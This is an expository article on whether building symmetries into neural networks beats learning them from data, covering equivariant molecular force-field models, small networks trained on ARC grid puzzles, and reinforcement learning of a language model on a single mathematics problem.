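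Some ordinary operations would break the symmetry. For example, many networks replace negative numbers with zero between layers. This turns the arrow (1, −1) into (1, 0), and a quarter turn anticlockwise then gives (0, 1). Doing the quarter turn first gives (1, 1), which has no negative numbers to replace, so the order changes the result. NequIP instead lengthens or shortens the whole arrow by an amount that doesn't depend on its direction. Every layer is equivariant, so the whole network is equivariant even before training, which is a hard restriction on its hypothesis class.

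The alternative is data augmentation, which leaves the network unconstrained. Each time a molecule comes up in training, the program rotates it at random and rotates the correct forces to match. Training then reduces the errors the network makes when its predicted forces don't rotate with the molecule, so it becomes approximately equivariant. Programs that solve puzzles from a few examples use similar methods. As with the distorted copies of handwritten characters, the designers still supply the knowledge, but through the data instead of the network.

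### How much data a symmetry saves

The ten-attribute example gives a rough idea of the effect. Suppose the learner knows that three of the ten yes/no attributes don't affect the answer. Objects that differ only in those three attributes must then have the same answer, so the 1,024 objects fall into 128 sets of eight, and only 2^128 of the 2^1024 categories remain possible. The formula for finite classes then gives 918 examples instead of 7,128, about an eighth as many.

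Tahmasebi and Jegelka (2023), in *The Exact Sample Complexity Gain from Invariances for Kernel Regression*, proved a more general result for kernel regression, a method that predicts by comparing a new input with the training inputs. With n examples, the error beyond what noise makes unavoidable is at most proportional to

(σ²V / n)^(s / (s + d/2)).

Here σ² is the amount of noise in the data and s measures how smooth the true function is. V and d are the volume and dimension of the input space when all transformed versions of an input count as one. They also showed that no other method can improve on this rate in the worst case.

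A finite group divides V by the number of transformations in the group, which has the same effect as multiplying n by that number. For example, a square has eight symmetries, so 1,000 examples are equivalent to 8,000 without the symmetry built in. A related analysis, *On the Sample Complexity of Learning under Invariance and Geometric Stability* (2021), found that the gain approaches the size of the group only as the data grow, at a rate that depends on the group.

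Rotations form a continuous group, so building them in can also lower d. A water molecule has three atoms and therefore nine coordinates. Fixing its centre leaves six, and treating all orientations as the same leaves three, the two bond lengths and the angle between them. If s is 6, lowering d from 6 to 3 raises the exponent from 2/3 to 4/5. Cutting the error to a tenth then takes about 18 times as much data instead of 32, and cutting it to a thousandth takes about 5,600 times as much instead of 31,600. The advantage of a continuous symmetry can therefore grow with the amount of data, because the learning curve is steeper.

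The effect should be small for larger molecules, because rotations remove only three dimensions whatever the molecule's size. Aspirin has 21 atoms, so the dimension d falls from 60 to 57. With s at 60, cutting the error to a tenth takes 30 times as much data instead of 32. These figures are only illustrative. The theorem covers invariant quantities, such as energy, on bounded spaces, and neural networks behave like kernel methods only under certain conditions.

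### 133 configurations against 133,500

NequIP's 2022 results on water and ice showed that it could learn from very few examples. An earlier network, DeePMD, was trained on 133,500 configurations from four simulations, one of liquid water and three of ice. Batzner and colleagues trained NequIP on 133 configurations from the same simulations. The table gives errors in thousandths of an electronvolt (meV), per ångström for forces and per molecule for energies. An ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre, about the length of a chemical bond.

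| | Force error, NequIP | Force error, DeePMD | Energy error, NequIP | Energy error, DeePMD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liquid water | 11.6 | 40.4 | 1.7 | 1.0 |
| Ice at 273 K | 9.9 | 43.3 | 4.3 | 0.7 |
| Ice at 330 K | 11.7 | 26.8 | 10.2 | 0.7 |
| Ice at 238 K, high pressure | 9.5 | 25.4 | 12.7 | 0.8 |

NequIP predicted forces much better than DeePMD with a thousandth of the data, but it predicted energies worse. Another version, trained with more weight on energies, reduced the energy errors on ice to between 2.5 and 3.9. Its force errors rose above DeePMD's on three of the four systems, so no version beat DeePMD on both forces and energies.

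The factor of a thousand also understates how much data NequIP learned from. Each configuration includes three force components for every atom. The simulations contained 64 or 96 water molecules, so the 133 configurations contained between about 77,000 and 115,000 force values. DeePMD's training set also held less information than its size suggests, because consecutive moments in a simulation look much alike. The comparison didn't include DeePMD trained on 133 configurations, or on 10,000, so it doesn't show how much data DeePMD needed.

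DeePMD, introduced in *Deep Potential Molecular Dynamics* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2017), also respects rotations, so comparing it with NequIP didn't test symmetry against no symmetry. DeePMD gives each atom its own set of axes, with one pointing along a bond and another at right angles to the molecule, and describes the atom's neighbours relative to them. The axes turn with the molecule, so rotating it doesn't change the description. NequIP and DeePMD differ in many other ways, and the comparison covered only one kind of substance, so the result can't show which difference mattered.

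Batzner and colleagues ran a better-controlled experiment on another set of water configurations. They trained otherwise identical networks with a maximum rotation order of 0, 1, 2 or 3, on between 10 and 1,000 configurations. Learning curves usually follow a power law, in which the error is proportional to N^b for N examples and b is negative. Methods normally differ in the constant in front but have similar values of b on the same data. The network with order 0 fitted this pattern. Those with order 1 or more had steeper curves, so their advantage grew with more data. Raising the order beyond 1 reduced the error further but didn't make the curve steeper. They found the same results when they adjusted for the networks' different numbers of weights.

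They attribute the steeper curve to equivariance. But the order-0 network also obeys the symmetry. Because it uses only distances, its energies are exactly invariant and its forces rotate exactly with the atoms. The experiment therefore shows the value of keeping directional information inside a symmetric network, not of symmetry itself. With 1,000 configurations of aspirin, the force error fell from 42.2 meV/Å at order 0 to 12.6, 8.5 and 8.2 at orders 1, 2 and 3.

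### Does the advantage last?

The computer scientist Richard Sutton argued in his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson* that AI systems with human knowledge built in tend to lose in the long run to general methods that use more computing power. If this holds for predicting forces between atoms, equivariant networks will outperform more general ones only while data and computing power are scarce.

Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues (2024), in *Does equivariance matter at scale?*, tested a similar idea on colliding objects. They simulated 400,000 scenes in which three to ten rigid objects fall and hit each other, and trained an ordinary transformer and an equivariant one to predict the objects' next positions. With little data, the equivariant network was far better. Augmentation closed this gap only when the ordinary transformer went through the data thousands of times.

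When data were practically unlimited, the equivariant network still had about half the error at every computing budget. Error fell at similar rates as the budget grew, with exponents of 0.27 for the ordinary network and 0.24 for the equivariant one, so the gap stayed about the same. However, Brehmer and colleagues measured computing in theoretical operations. Equivariant networks often use hardware less efficiently, and two of the study's models with the same operation count could differ tenfold in training time. The largest budget was also about a million times smaller than that of the largest language models of the time.

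*Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields* (Ngo and Ravanbakhsh, October 2025) reported a widening gap between networks with and without built-in rotational symmetry. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh trained four networks to predict energies and forces on up to 34 million molecules. If data are the only limit, the error is proportional to D^(−β), where D is the amount of data, so halving the error takes 2^(1/β) times as much data. The last column gives the equivalent figure for computing power, calculated from the paper's separate exponents for computing power.

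| Network | How it handles directions | β | Data to halve the error | Computing to halve the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | Raw directions, no symmetry | 0.31 | 9.4 times | 132 times |
| EGNN | Symmetric, with arrows | 0.39 | 5.9 times | 55 times |
| GemNet-OC | Symmetric, with distances and angles | 0.50 | 4 times | 15 times |
| eSEN | Symmetric, with higher-order tensors | 0.75 | 2.5 times | 5.6 times |

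The ranking also held when Ngo and Ravanbakhsh measured training time in hours on identical hardware. They conclude that designers shouldn't leave a network to learn symmetry on its own, especially at scale.

They also tested whether training could teach the unconstrained network the symmetry instead. After many of its 100 passes over 1 per cent of the data, the network eventually overfitted. Adding rotated copies to the data prevented this and restored the original slope without making it steeper, so the copies worked about as well as fresh data. Adding a penalty for inconsistent answers on five rotated copies of each molecule slightly improved the data exponent, but it took six times as much computation, and the slope against computing power stayed the same.

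This is the strongest evidence against applying Sutton's lesson to forces, but symmetry explains only part of it. EGNN, GemNet-OC and eSEN all obey rotational symmetry, yet their exponents differ a lot. Only the step from the unconstrained network to EGNN adds the symmetry, and it raises β by just 0.08, less than either of the other steps. The rest must come from how much geometric detail the networks carry and from other design differences. On theoretical grounds, Ngo and Ravanbakhsh also point out that removing three dimensions from the description of a large molecule can't account for such a dramatic change in slope.

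The unconstrained network may also have been a weak baseline. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh left out ordinary transformers because these became unstable in training at larger sizes, and they didn't test a kind of pretraining that has helped other unconstrained force models. Each model also had to fit on a single graphics processor.

### Transformers that learn the symmetry

A transformer without built-in rotational symmetry can be trained to predict forces, but much depends on how it learns about rotation. *Learning Inter-Atomic Potentials without Explicit Equivariance* (Elhag, Raja and colleagues, 2025) proposes a method called TransIP, which adds a second training goal. A small extra network must predict a rotated molecule's internal representation from the original molecule's representation and the rotation. It can do this only if rotation changes the main network's representations in a regular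 way.

They compared this with augmentation alone, using transformers with 14 million parameters. After five passes through one million training molecules, the average force error was 255 meV/Å for TransIP and 600 for augmentation. With two and four million molecules, TransIP still predicted forces better, but the two methods' energy errors per atom became similar. In a separate comparison of model sizes, also after five passes, the force errors were:

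| Size of transformer | TransIP | Augmentation alone |
|---|---|---|
| 14 million parameters | 147 | 180 |
| 85 million | 74 | 368 |
| 302 million | 58 | 485 |

The larger augmented networks did worse than the smaller ones. A larger transformer can in principle do whatever a smaller one can, so the larger networks probably hadn't trained for long enough or with suitable settings. Some of TransIP's lead may therefore come from making short training runs more effective. Neither TransIP nor the augmented networks have the symmetry built in, so this result compares ways of teaching a symmetry and doesn't test whether to build it in.

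Elhag and colleagues compared TransIP with eSEN, an equivariant network. After 80 passes through four million molecules, the largest TransIP model had a force error of 14.7 meV/Å, while the small and medium versions of eSEN had errors of 11.1 and 6.8. By then TransIP was also receiving the distances between atoms as extra input, so it had some invariant information built in. It ran faster, handling about 25,000 atoms a second compared with 15,000 for the small eSEN.

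For other properties of molecules, unconstrained networks have caught up. *Unconstrained learning of equivariant atomistic properties* (Abbott, Pegolo and colleagues, October 2026) tested PET, a transformer that learns rotational symmetry by augmentation, on electrical and magnetic properties and the distribution of electrons, but not on forces. As PET grew from 2.8 to 64.9 million parameters, its errors and its departures from exact symmetry generally shrank. On two electrical properties, a version with 11 million parameters was faster and more accurate than a published equivariant model. The training set for these properties had 1.66 million arrangements of molecules, far more than the 133 configurations discussed earlier.

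PET also did well in a test with very little data. Abbott and colleagues trained networks on one arrangement of 64 gold atoms and tested them on 99 others. In solid gold, an atom's surroundings are so regular that arrows towards its neighbours almost cancel out, as do objects of orders 2 and 3, so equivariant networks limited to low orders have little directional information to use. These networks could fit some of the more complicated quantities in the training example, but on new arrangements often did no better than predicting zero. PET predicted all of them well. An equivariant network with high enough orders did too, but it ran more slowly. A network can therefore have the correct symmetry and still be too restricted to learn the answer, because its designers must also choose a maximum order, and the laws of physics don't determine that choice.

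Approximate symmetry did little harm to most of PET's predictions. When PET predicted a molecule's spectrum badly, the prediction often varied with the molecule's orientation, but averaging over many orientations seldom helped. These large errors probably arose because the training data had few similar molecules. The distribution of electrons was harder to predict, and for its most complicated components, the error due to broken symmetry was at least half as large as the remaining error, even in the largest model.

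### When building it in still pays

For predicting forces, building in the symmetry is most useful when data are scarce or accuracy matters more than speed. With training sets of up to tens of millions of molecules, the best equivariant networks in these comparisons are still more accurate than the unconstrained ones. Exact symmetry also matters when predictions must not change with orientation, although averaging predictions over many orientations can also provide it, with more computation.

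Scale replaces built-in symmetry most convincingly when there are a million or more examples and augmentation is easy, or when the properties need high rotation orders. Speed and memory can also determine which model is more practical. PET's largest model could process 14 times as many atoms at once as a large NequIP model on the same graphics processor. Scale can also replace built-in symmetry in image recognition. *The Lie Derivative for Measuring Learned Equivariance* (2022) found that more data, larger models and better training did more to make vision networks equivariant than design changes meant to do so. But these networks were less equivariant on new images than on their training images, and less still on images of an unfamiliar kind, whereas a built-in symmetry doesn't weaken on unfamiliar inputs.

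Sutton's lesson may apply better to what people only think they know. Sargsyan and Hsu (2026), in *Position*, argue that hand-made approximations in quantum chemistry are no longer improving much and that machine learning should replace this work. They still favour building physical symmetries into the networks. An approximation that chemists chose by intuition may exclude the right answer, which rotational symmetry can't do.

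### Symmetries that hold only approximately

A symmetry of a physical system can fail to hold for a network's inputs if the designer leaves something out of them. In Brehmer and colleagues' simulations, objects fall, so up and down are different. The problem has full rotational symmetry only because the network also receives the direction of gravity, which rotates with everything else.

Suppose a designer left the direction of gravity out of the input, and the network had to predict where a ball released from rest would go. The ball looks the same from every direction, so rotating it about its centre doesn't change the input. An equivariant network's prediction must then stay the same under every rotation too, and the only such movement is none at all. The network would predict that the ball stays in the air, however many falling balls it had trained on. Augmentation with random rotations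 wouldn't help, because the training data would then contain balls falling in every direction, and the prediction with the smallest average squared error would again be no movement.

A small departure from symmetry is less damaging, and a false assumption of symmetry can even help while data are scarce. Suppose a quantity is expected to be the same on both sides of an object, but is really 10.1 on the left and 9.9 on the right. Each measurement has random noise with a standard deviation of 1. One learner assumes symmetry and averages all its measurements. A second estimates each side separately. A third has a soft preference for symmetry, so it estimates the difference between the sides and shrinks it towards zero by an amount that suits a true difference of this size. The table gives their expected squared errors.

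| Measurements per side | Assumes symmetry | Treats sides separately | Soft preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.060 | 0.100 | 0.058 |
| 50 | 0.020 | 0.020 | 0.015 |
| 500 | 0.011 | 0.002 | 0.0019 |

With fewer than 50 measurements per side, the learner that wrongly assumes symmetry beats the one that assumes nothing. With more measurements, the error of the learner that assumes symmetry approaches 0.01 and never falls below that. The learner with a soft preference for symmetry does best throughout, which fits the experiments on approximate symmetries that Wilson cites, but it needs a rough estimate of the difference between the sides. If the estimate is far too small, it behaves like the learner that assumes symmetry, and if the estimate is far too large, it behaves like the one that treats the sides separately. Its expected error is never higher than the worse of those two.

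## ARC puzzles solved by small networks trained from scratch

ARC is a collection of coloured-grid puzzles, each with a different rule. Several small networks trained on little besides ARC solve about half the puzzles in its first version. Their designers made an assumption about the puzzles similar to the physical law that rotating a molecule rotates the forces on its atoms, though no such law holds for ARC.

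### The puzzles and the knowledge they assume

The AI researcher François Chollet published ARC, short for Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, in 2019. Each puzzle has a few worked examples, usually about three, each an input grid and its output grid. Grids have at most 30 rows and 30 columns, and each cell is one of ten colours. The solver must work out the rule and produce the output for a new input. It gets two attempts, and an attempt fails if any cell is wrong. In one puzzle, lines divide each grid into boxes, and the rule is to colour the top box red, the bottom one blue, the left one yellow, the right one green and the middle one magenta. In another, the solver must extend a green line until it meets a red one, turning whenever it hits a wall.

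Chollet wanted to measure how efficiently a system acquires skills that its designers didn't prepare it for. A high score alone can't show this, because the designers may have built in the skill. ARC therefore specifies the knowledge a solver may start with. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) lists ideas such as objects, basic topology and elementary arithmetic, which children normally have by the age of four. The public training puzzles cover all of this knowledge. Differences in score would reflect differences in learning if every solver started with only this knowledge, but designers can supply more.

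Two people who tried the original private test puzzles scored 97 and 98 per cent. At least two members of the public solved each test puzzle in ARC-AGI-2, a harder version from 2025 with the same format.

### A small network that revises its answer

In June 2025 the company Sapient presented the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM), a network with 27 million parameters that scored 40.3 per cent on the original version of ARC, now called ARC-AGI-1. A few months later *Less is More* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, 2025) described a simpler network, the Tiny Recursive Model (TRM), with two layers and 7 million parameters. It scored 44.6 per cent on ARC-AGI-1 and 7.8 per cent on ARC-AGI-2. A network of HRM's size that predicted its answer directly scored 21.0 and 0.0 per cent on the same two tests.

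TRM uses one small network to update a current answer and a second set of numbers that serves as scratch paper. The network updates the scratch numbers six times, using the input grid, the current answer and the previous scratch numbers, and then updates the answer from the scratch numbers. It goes through this cycle three times in each refinement step and takes up to 16 steps. During training, the program compares the answer with the correct one after each step, so the network learns to improve the unfinished answer it starts from.

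TRM trained on the worked examples of 160 puzzles from a related collection, ConceptARC, and all 800 public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, including the 400 on which Jolicoeur-Martineau then tested it. Every solver may study a puzzle's worked examples, and TRM never trained on the answers to the test inputs. But it uses the examples in an unusual way. *What Limits Recursive Reasoning Models* (2026) explains that networks of this family never receive a puzzle's examples together, because each input-output pair becomes a separate training item. At test time the network receives only the new input grid and an identifier, a list of 512 numbers that training has adjusted for that puzzle.

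Whatever the network has learned about the puzzle's rule must therefore be in the identifier or the weights. The figure of 7 million parameters excludes the identifiers. Each of the 960 puzzles has a thousand altered copies, and every copy has its own identifier, so the identifiers add about 490 million numbers, or about half a million per puzzle.

### What a thousand altered copies assume

Two or three examples are far too few to train a network, so TRM's training program makes the thousand copies by swapping colours, rotating, reflecting and shifting the grids. There are eight ways to rotate or reflect a square grid and 10! ways to rearrange ten colours, which makes about 29 million versions of each puzzle before shifting.

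Jolicoeur-Martineau presents this data augmentation as a way to improve generalisation on small data sets. It also encodes an assumption about the hypothesis class, namely which changes leave a rule intact. The exact assumption depends on the identifiers.

Suppose the rule is "turn blue cells red" and all the recoloured copies share one identifier. Blue turns red in some copies, while green turns yellow or red turns blue in others. By giving them all the same identifier, the designer claims that the rule stays the same under every swap of colours. There are ten billion fixed tables for recolouring a grid cell by cell, and only the one that leaves every colour alone has this property. The network therefore cannot learn the real rule, just as the equivariant network without the direction of gravity cannot learn that balls fall.

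HRM and TRM avoid this by giving each recoloured or rotated copy of a puzzle its own identifier. The only assumption is then that if a rule can occur, its recoloured and rotated versions can too. This excludes no rule, but it affects what the network learns. One small set of weights has to handle "blue turns red", "green turns yellow" and hundreds of similar copies, which probably favours a general recolouring procedure that takes the colours from the identifier.

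Separate identifiers also let TRM train on rotated copies of puzzles in which direction matters, such as those where objects fall to the bottom of the grid. *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (2026) describes a solver that writes candidate programs for each puzzle. Its developers considered rotating the examples to get more cases for checking the programs, but dropped the idea because of such puzzles. A correct program for falling objects would fail on a rotated example. In TRM's training, a rotated copy with its own identifier is just another puzzle, in which objects fall sideways.

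At test time, TRM answers up to a thousand altered copies of the new input. The program then reverses the alteration in each answer and picks the most common result. This vote relies on the further assumption that errors caused by particular colours or orientations will differ from copy to copy, while correct answers will agree.

ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark, found in *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* that HRM did nearly as well with 300 copies as with 1,000, and that with 30 it came within 4 per cent of its best score.

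### Taking a trained network apart

*Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1* (Roye-Azar, Vargas-Naranjo and colleagues, December 2025) reports tests on a trained TRM released by ARC Prize. The model had one guess on each of the 400 public evaluation puzzles.

| Condition | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|
| Vote over 1,000 copies | 40.00% |
| One pass on the original puzzle, no vote | 29.25% |
| Vote, with a blank or random identifier | 0.00% |
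| Vote, after the first refinement step | 38.25% |
| Vote, after the fourth and last refinement step | 40.50% |

The vote adds 10.75 points, so more than a quarter of the score depends on an assumption about symmetry that operates after training.

Roye-Azar and colleagues suggest that the identifier works like a key that retrieves a stored procedure for the puzzle, though they didn't examine the network's internals. The score of zero is not very surprising, because without the worked examples or the right identifier, the network has no information about the rule. A person who saw only the test input would also score close to zero. But the result means that this network can't attempt a new puzzle without more training, whereas a language model can read the new puzzle's examples and answer.

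The network reached 94.4 per cent of its final accuracy after one refinement step, which suggests that repeated refinement matters little after training, but it matters a great deal during training. When ARC Prize raised HRM's maximum number of refinement loops from one to eight, the score doubled. Training with up to 16 loops also improved HRM's answers after a single loop by more than 15 points. HRM's best-known feature, a slow module that plans and a fast one that fills in details, contributed little. An ordinary transformer of the same size came within about five points of HRM's score without any tuning.

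ARC Prize also trained HRM on only the 400 evaluation puzzles, without the training puzzles or ConceptARC. It scored 31 per cent instead of 41, so the other 560 puzzles added about 10 points. Most of the score came from the test puzzles' own worked examples and augmented copies of them. On hidden puzzles that its developers had never seen, HRM scored 32 per cent on ARC-AGI-1 and 2 per cent on ARC-AGI-2.

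### Treating the grid as a picture

HRM and TRM read a grid as a string of 900 symbols. Hu, Cy and colleagues (2025), in *ARC Is a Vision Problem!*, treated the grid as a picture. They placed each grid on a larger canvas and trained a standard vision transformer with 18 million parameters to turn input pictures into output pictures. It solved 54.5 per cent of the ARC-AGI-1 evaluation puzzles. Combined with a second type of vision network, it solved 60.4 per cent, close to the 60.2 per cent that an earlier study found for the average person.

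They started with a network that had none of their visual assumptions and added these one at a time.

| What the network has | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|
| Cells in one long row | 26.8% |
| Row and column positions | 43.0% |
| Patches of two by two canvas cells, with shifts of one cell | 45.4% |
| Shifts to anywhere on the canvas | 48.3% |
| Enlargement by whole-number factors | 54.5% |

The largest gain, 16.2 points, came from building in the fact that a grid has two dimensions, which a person would hardly call an assumption. The other additions, which mostly concern shifts and changes of size, brought 11.5 points. The gain from each addition depends on the order in which they are made. In the finished network, replacing two-dimensional relative positions with one-dimensional ones lowered the score by only 3.5 points.

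Hu and colleagues treat rotated, reflected and recoloured copies of a puzzle as new puzzles with their own identifiers, while shifted and enlarged copies keep the original's identifier. Shifting and enlarging therefore rest on a stronger assumption, that the rule itself doesn't change, which is only nearly true. A two-by-two square on the canvas may be four cells or one enlarged cell, so for a rule like "move everything one cell to the right", the network has to infer the scale from the rest of the picture.

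The vision network also depends on voting over many views of the input. With one guess, it solved 35.9 per cent of the puzzles from a single view and 49.8 per cent by voting over 510 views. A second guess raised the voting result to 54.5 per cent.

The network first trained on the 400 training puzzles, with 1,000 extra examples of each from a set called RE-ARC. It then trained for about 70 seconds on altered copies of the examples from the one puzzle it had to solve. When Hu and colleagues skipped the first stage of training, the score fell to 26.4 per cent. Training on other puzzles therefore helped this network more than it helped HRM, perhaps because RE-ARC supplied so many more examples.

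### Learning by compression

Liao and Gu (2025), in *ARC-AGI Without Pretraining*, trained a separate network from scratch on each puzzle. Their program, CompressARC, uses a network of only 76,000 parameters and solved 20 per cent of the evaluation puzzles, taking about 20 minutes for each.

Imagine the shortest computer program that prints all of a puzzle's grids, with the missing output filled in any way at all. If the examples follow a simple rule, the shortest program will probably use that rule, and so fill in the missing grid correctly. Nobody can search through all programs, so Liao and Gu fixed the program's form. A network turns a set of random numbers, z, into coloured grids, and training adjusts the network's weights and the distribution of z to minimise

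KL(N(μ, Σ) ‖ N(0, I)) + cross-entropy(predicted colours, known grids).

The first term measures how much information z must carry beyond pure noise, and the second measures how much more it would take to correct the network's mistakes in the known grids. The second term doesn't include the unknown output, so it penalizes no answer directly, and whatever gives the known grids the shortest description determines the answer.

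On the puzzle with the coloured boxes, the network first copied the dividing lines, then produced blobs of colour. After about 350 of its 2,000 training steps, it had matched the colours to the right directions. By the end of training, 14 of the 18 parts of z carried no information. The other four encoded information including where the lines were and which colour went with which direction.

Liao and Gu built symmetries into the network so that reordering a puzzle's examples, swapping its colours, or rotating or flipping it doesn't change its default probability. A rule and its recoloured version are therefore equally likely in advance, as with TRM's separate identifiers. A rule can still distinguish top from bottom, as with the coloured boxes, if z carries the extra information. Each asymmetry takes extra bits to encode, so the preference for symmetry is soft.

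A standard image network, also trained on one puzzle at a time, solved only 0.75 per cent. It lacked both the compression method and the built-in symmetries, so the comparison can't separate their effects. CompressARC also has hand-made layers that, for example, shift a pattern by one cell or carry the largest value so far along a row, and Liao and Gu describe the design as heavily engineered. They used the hundreds of public training puzzles to decide which layers would be useful. CompressARC solved 34.75 per cent of those puzzles, either because the layers suit them better or because they are easier.

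The vision network's score of 26.4 per cent without the first phase is a better comparison. That version also trained only on the puzzle it was solving, but it got its symmetries from altered copies instead of special layers. The two methods supplied much the same symmetries and gave fairly similar scores.

A moderate score doesn't require learning. Liao and Gu's comparison includes a brute-force search through possible rules that solved 40 per cent of a different set of ARC-AGI-1 puzzles without any training. Somebody had to supply those rules, which took the place of TRM's training.

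### The simplified model of 2026

*Simpler Tiny Recursive Models* (Glass, Zhang and Swoboda, 2026) describes a network that works without TRM's alternation between answer and scratch numbers. In Jolicoeur-Martineau's tests on very hard Sudokus, using only one set of numbers had cut TRM's accuracy from 87.4 to 71.9 per cent. The newer network also keeps a single set, but each number is a running average of the network's outputs. Some averages change quickly and others slowly, and the network reads its answer only from the slower half. It solved 91.2 per cent of new Sudokus with the averaging and 55.0 per cent without it, even though the version without it fitted 99.3 per cent of the Sudokus it trained on.

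Their model solved 50.0 per cent of ARC-AGI-1 and 8.3 per cent of ARC-AGI-2, compared with TRM's 44.6 and 7.8 per cent, using the same puzzles and the same kinds of altered copies. The difference on ARC-AGI-2 is less than one puzzle out of 120. The gain on ARC-AGI-1 is larger, about 22 puzzles out of 400, and must come from the network and its training, because the stated symmetries didn't change. Glass and colleagues mention another descendant, the Universal Reasoning Model, which reached 53.8 and 16.0 per cent but has twice as many layers and trained for twice as long.

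### Large pretrained models

By late 2026, large pretrained models had left these networks far behind. The scores below for large models are from ARC Prize's *Results*.

| | Training data | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CompressARC | The one puzzle | 20% | 4% |
| HRM | ARC and ConceptARC | 40.3% | 5.0% |
| TRM | ARC and ConceptARC | 44.6% | 7.8% |
| Glass and colleagues' model | ARC and ConceptARC | 50.0% | 8.3% |
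| Vision network | ARC and RE-ARC | 54.5% | 8.3% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Very large general collections | 98.5% | 93.8% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Very large general collections | 98.5% | 94.2% |
| GPT-6.2 | Very large general collections | 98.5% | 95.8% |

The real gap is probably a little wider, because the small networks were scored on public puzzles and ARC Prize tests large models on unpublished ones. The large models' lead on ARC-AGI-2 is recent. In December 2025, the best commercial model ARC Prize had verified scored 37.6 per cent.

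ARC-AGI-3, released in 2026, replaces the grids with small games that have no instructions. Players must find out by experiment what the goal is and how the game works, and they score higher if they need fewer actions. In March the leading models scored below 1 per cent. In September, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent when it could carry forward only its own written notes, and 99.9 per cent with software that preserved its internal reasoning from one request to the next. With that software, it used fewer actions than the median person on 96 per cent of levels. By November, GPT-6.2 had scored 100 per cent.

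These models have already learned an enormous amount before they see a puzzle, including some things about ARC. Chollet and colleagues noticed that Gemini 3, when given a grid as bare numbers with no mention of ARC or colours, referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, the colours ARC uses for those numbers. They conclude that ARC data were well represented in its training and probably helped it, but they can't say by how much. So neither group of scores measures learning from two or three examples alone. The small networks' prior knowledge is easier to list, because most of it comes from their code and a few hundred puzzles.

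### How much the invariances explain

Training TRM to the end without altered copies would show how much the copies contribute during training. Roye-Azar and colleagues began training one version with copies and one without, but stopped both after 2,500 of about 778,000 steps, when the version without copies had solved 0.38 per cent of the puzzles and the version with copies had solved none. The vote's 10.75 points are a lower limit on what the symmetries contribute to TRM, because they don't include the copies' effect during training.

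The symmetries can't be the whole explanation. ARC Prize doubled HRM's score by adding refinement loops, without changing the altered copies. The symmetries should also hold about as well for ARC-AGI-2, where a rotated or recoloured puzzle is just as reasonable as the original, yet TRM solved only 7.8 per cent of its public puzzles, against 44.6 per cent for ARC-AGI-1. If the symmetries narrowed the possible rules to a class close to the true one, two or three examples would usually be enough to pick out the rule. But treating colours and directions as interchangeable still leaves a vast number of rules for counting, enclosing, copying and so on, and the network's preferences among these must come from somewhere else.

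Much of that seems to come from examples of other rules. *Structured Sparse Memory for Recurrent Reasoning* (2026) reports that generated examples, in the style of RE-ARC, improved its network's results on ARC-AGI-2 more than any other change it tested. The network solved 28.5 per cent of ARC-AGI-2 in two guesses when trained with examples generated for the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, and did clearly better with examples generated for ARC-AGI-2's own training puzzles. According to the paper, rotations and colour swaps mainly teach the network that position and colour don't matter, while generated examples give it a stronger prior about particular puzzles.

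The two kinds of augmentation require very different amounts of knowledge. A designer can rotate a grid without understanding the puzzle, even if it is a test puzzle that nobody has solved. Generating a new example requires already knowing the rule, as the program-writing solver's developers pointed out when they gave up on augmentation. Training on generated examples therefore gives the network information about the solutions to the training puzzles, and it learns what ARC rules tend to be like.

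Training on rotated copies of a puzzle can hurt performance when the assumption behind them is slightly false. Besides ARC, Jolicoeur-Martineau trained TRM to find the shortest path through mazes, again with rotated and reflected copies. A rotated shortest path is still a shortest path, but many mazes have several, and the test accepts only the one that a particular tie-breaking rule selects. The rotated path may not be the one the rule selects for the rotated maze. When Glass and colleagues trained TRM without copies, it solved 84.6 per cent of the test mazes. It solved 11.7 per cent when trained with the rotated paths, and 94.5 per cent when they recalculated the path for each rotated maze.

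## Training a language model on a single problem

The large pretrained models that lead on ARC start with knowledge that is hard to list. An experiment in *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gives some idea of how much such knowledge can matter. The researchers trained a pretrained language model on one mathematics problem, and its accuracy on 500 other problems doubled.

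### The wind problem

Most of the experiments used Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which has 1.5 billion parameters and was pretrained on a lot of mathematical text. In one of the training problems, the pressure of the wind on a sail is proportional to the sail's area times the cube of the wind's speed. At 8 miles an hour, the pressure on 2 square feet is 4 pounds. The model has to find the speed at which the pressure on 4 square feet is 32 pounds.

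The answer is the cube root of 2,048, or about 12.7, though the data set wrongly gives it as 12.8. Each training step has three parts:

1. The model writes 1,024 answers to the problem, in groups of eight.
2. A program compares each final answer with 12.8 and gives a reward of 1 for a match and 0 otherwise.
3. An algorithm called GRPO adjusts the model's weights to make the better answers in each group more likely and the worse ones less likely.

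The size of the adjustment depends on an answer's advantage,

A = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation.

If one answer in eight is right, it gets an advantage of 2.65 and each of the others gets −0.38. If all eight are right, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group. The training also includes a small bonus for varied output. This general method is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

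MATH500 is a standard set of 500 competition problems, and the last column averages it with five harder tests.

| Training problems | MATH500 | Average of six tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.0% | 17.6% |
| The wind problem | 72.8% | 35.0% |
| One geometry problem | 73.6% | 35.7% |
| 1,209 problems, including both of these | 73.6% | 35.9% |

Wang and colleagues had chosen the two problems using an earlier training run on all 1,209, but nearly every problem they tried on its own raised the MATH500 score by about 30 points. The exceptions were two problems that the model almost never got right, which raised the score by 18 and 9 points.

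Within 100 steps, the model learned to solve the wind problem nearly every time, but its test scores kept rising slowly after that. After about 1,400 steps, its answers to the wind problem mixed the correct calculation with gibberish in several languages, while its answers to the test problems stayed readable and mostly correct.

### Four bits

The reward is either yes or no, so it carries at most one bit of information. Before training, the model answered 12.8 in 8 of 128 attempts, and at those odds the reward carries about a third of a bit on average. Once the model gets the answer right nearly every time, the reward carries almost no information.

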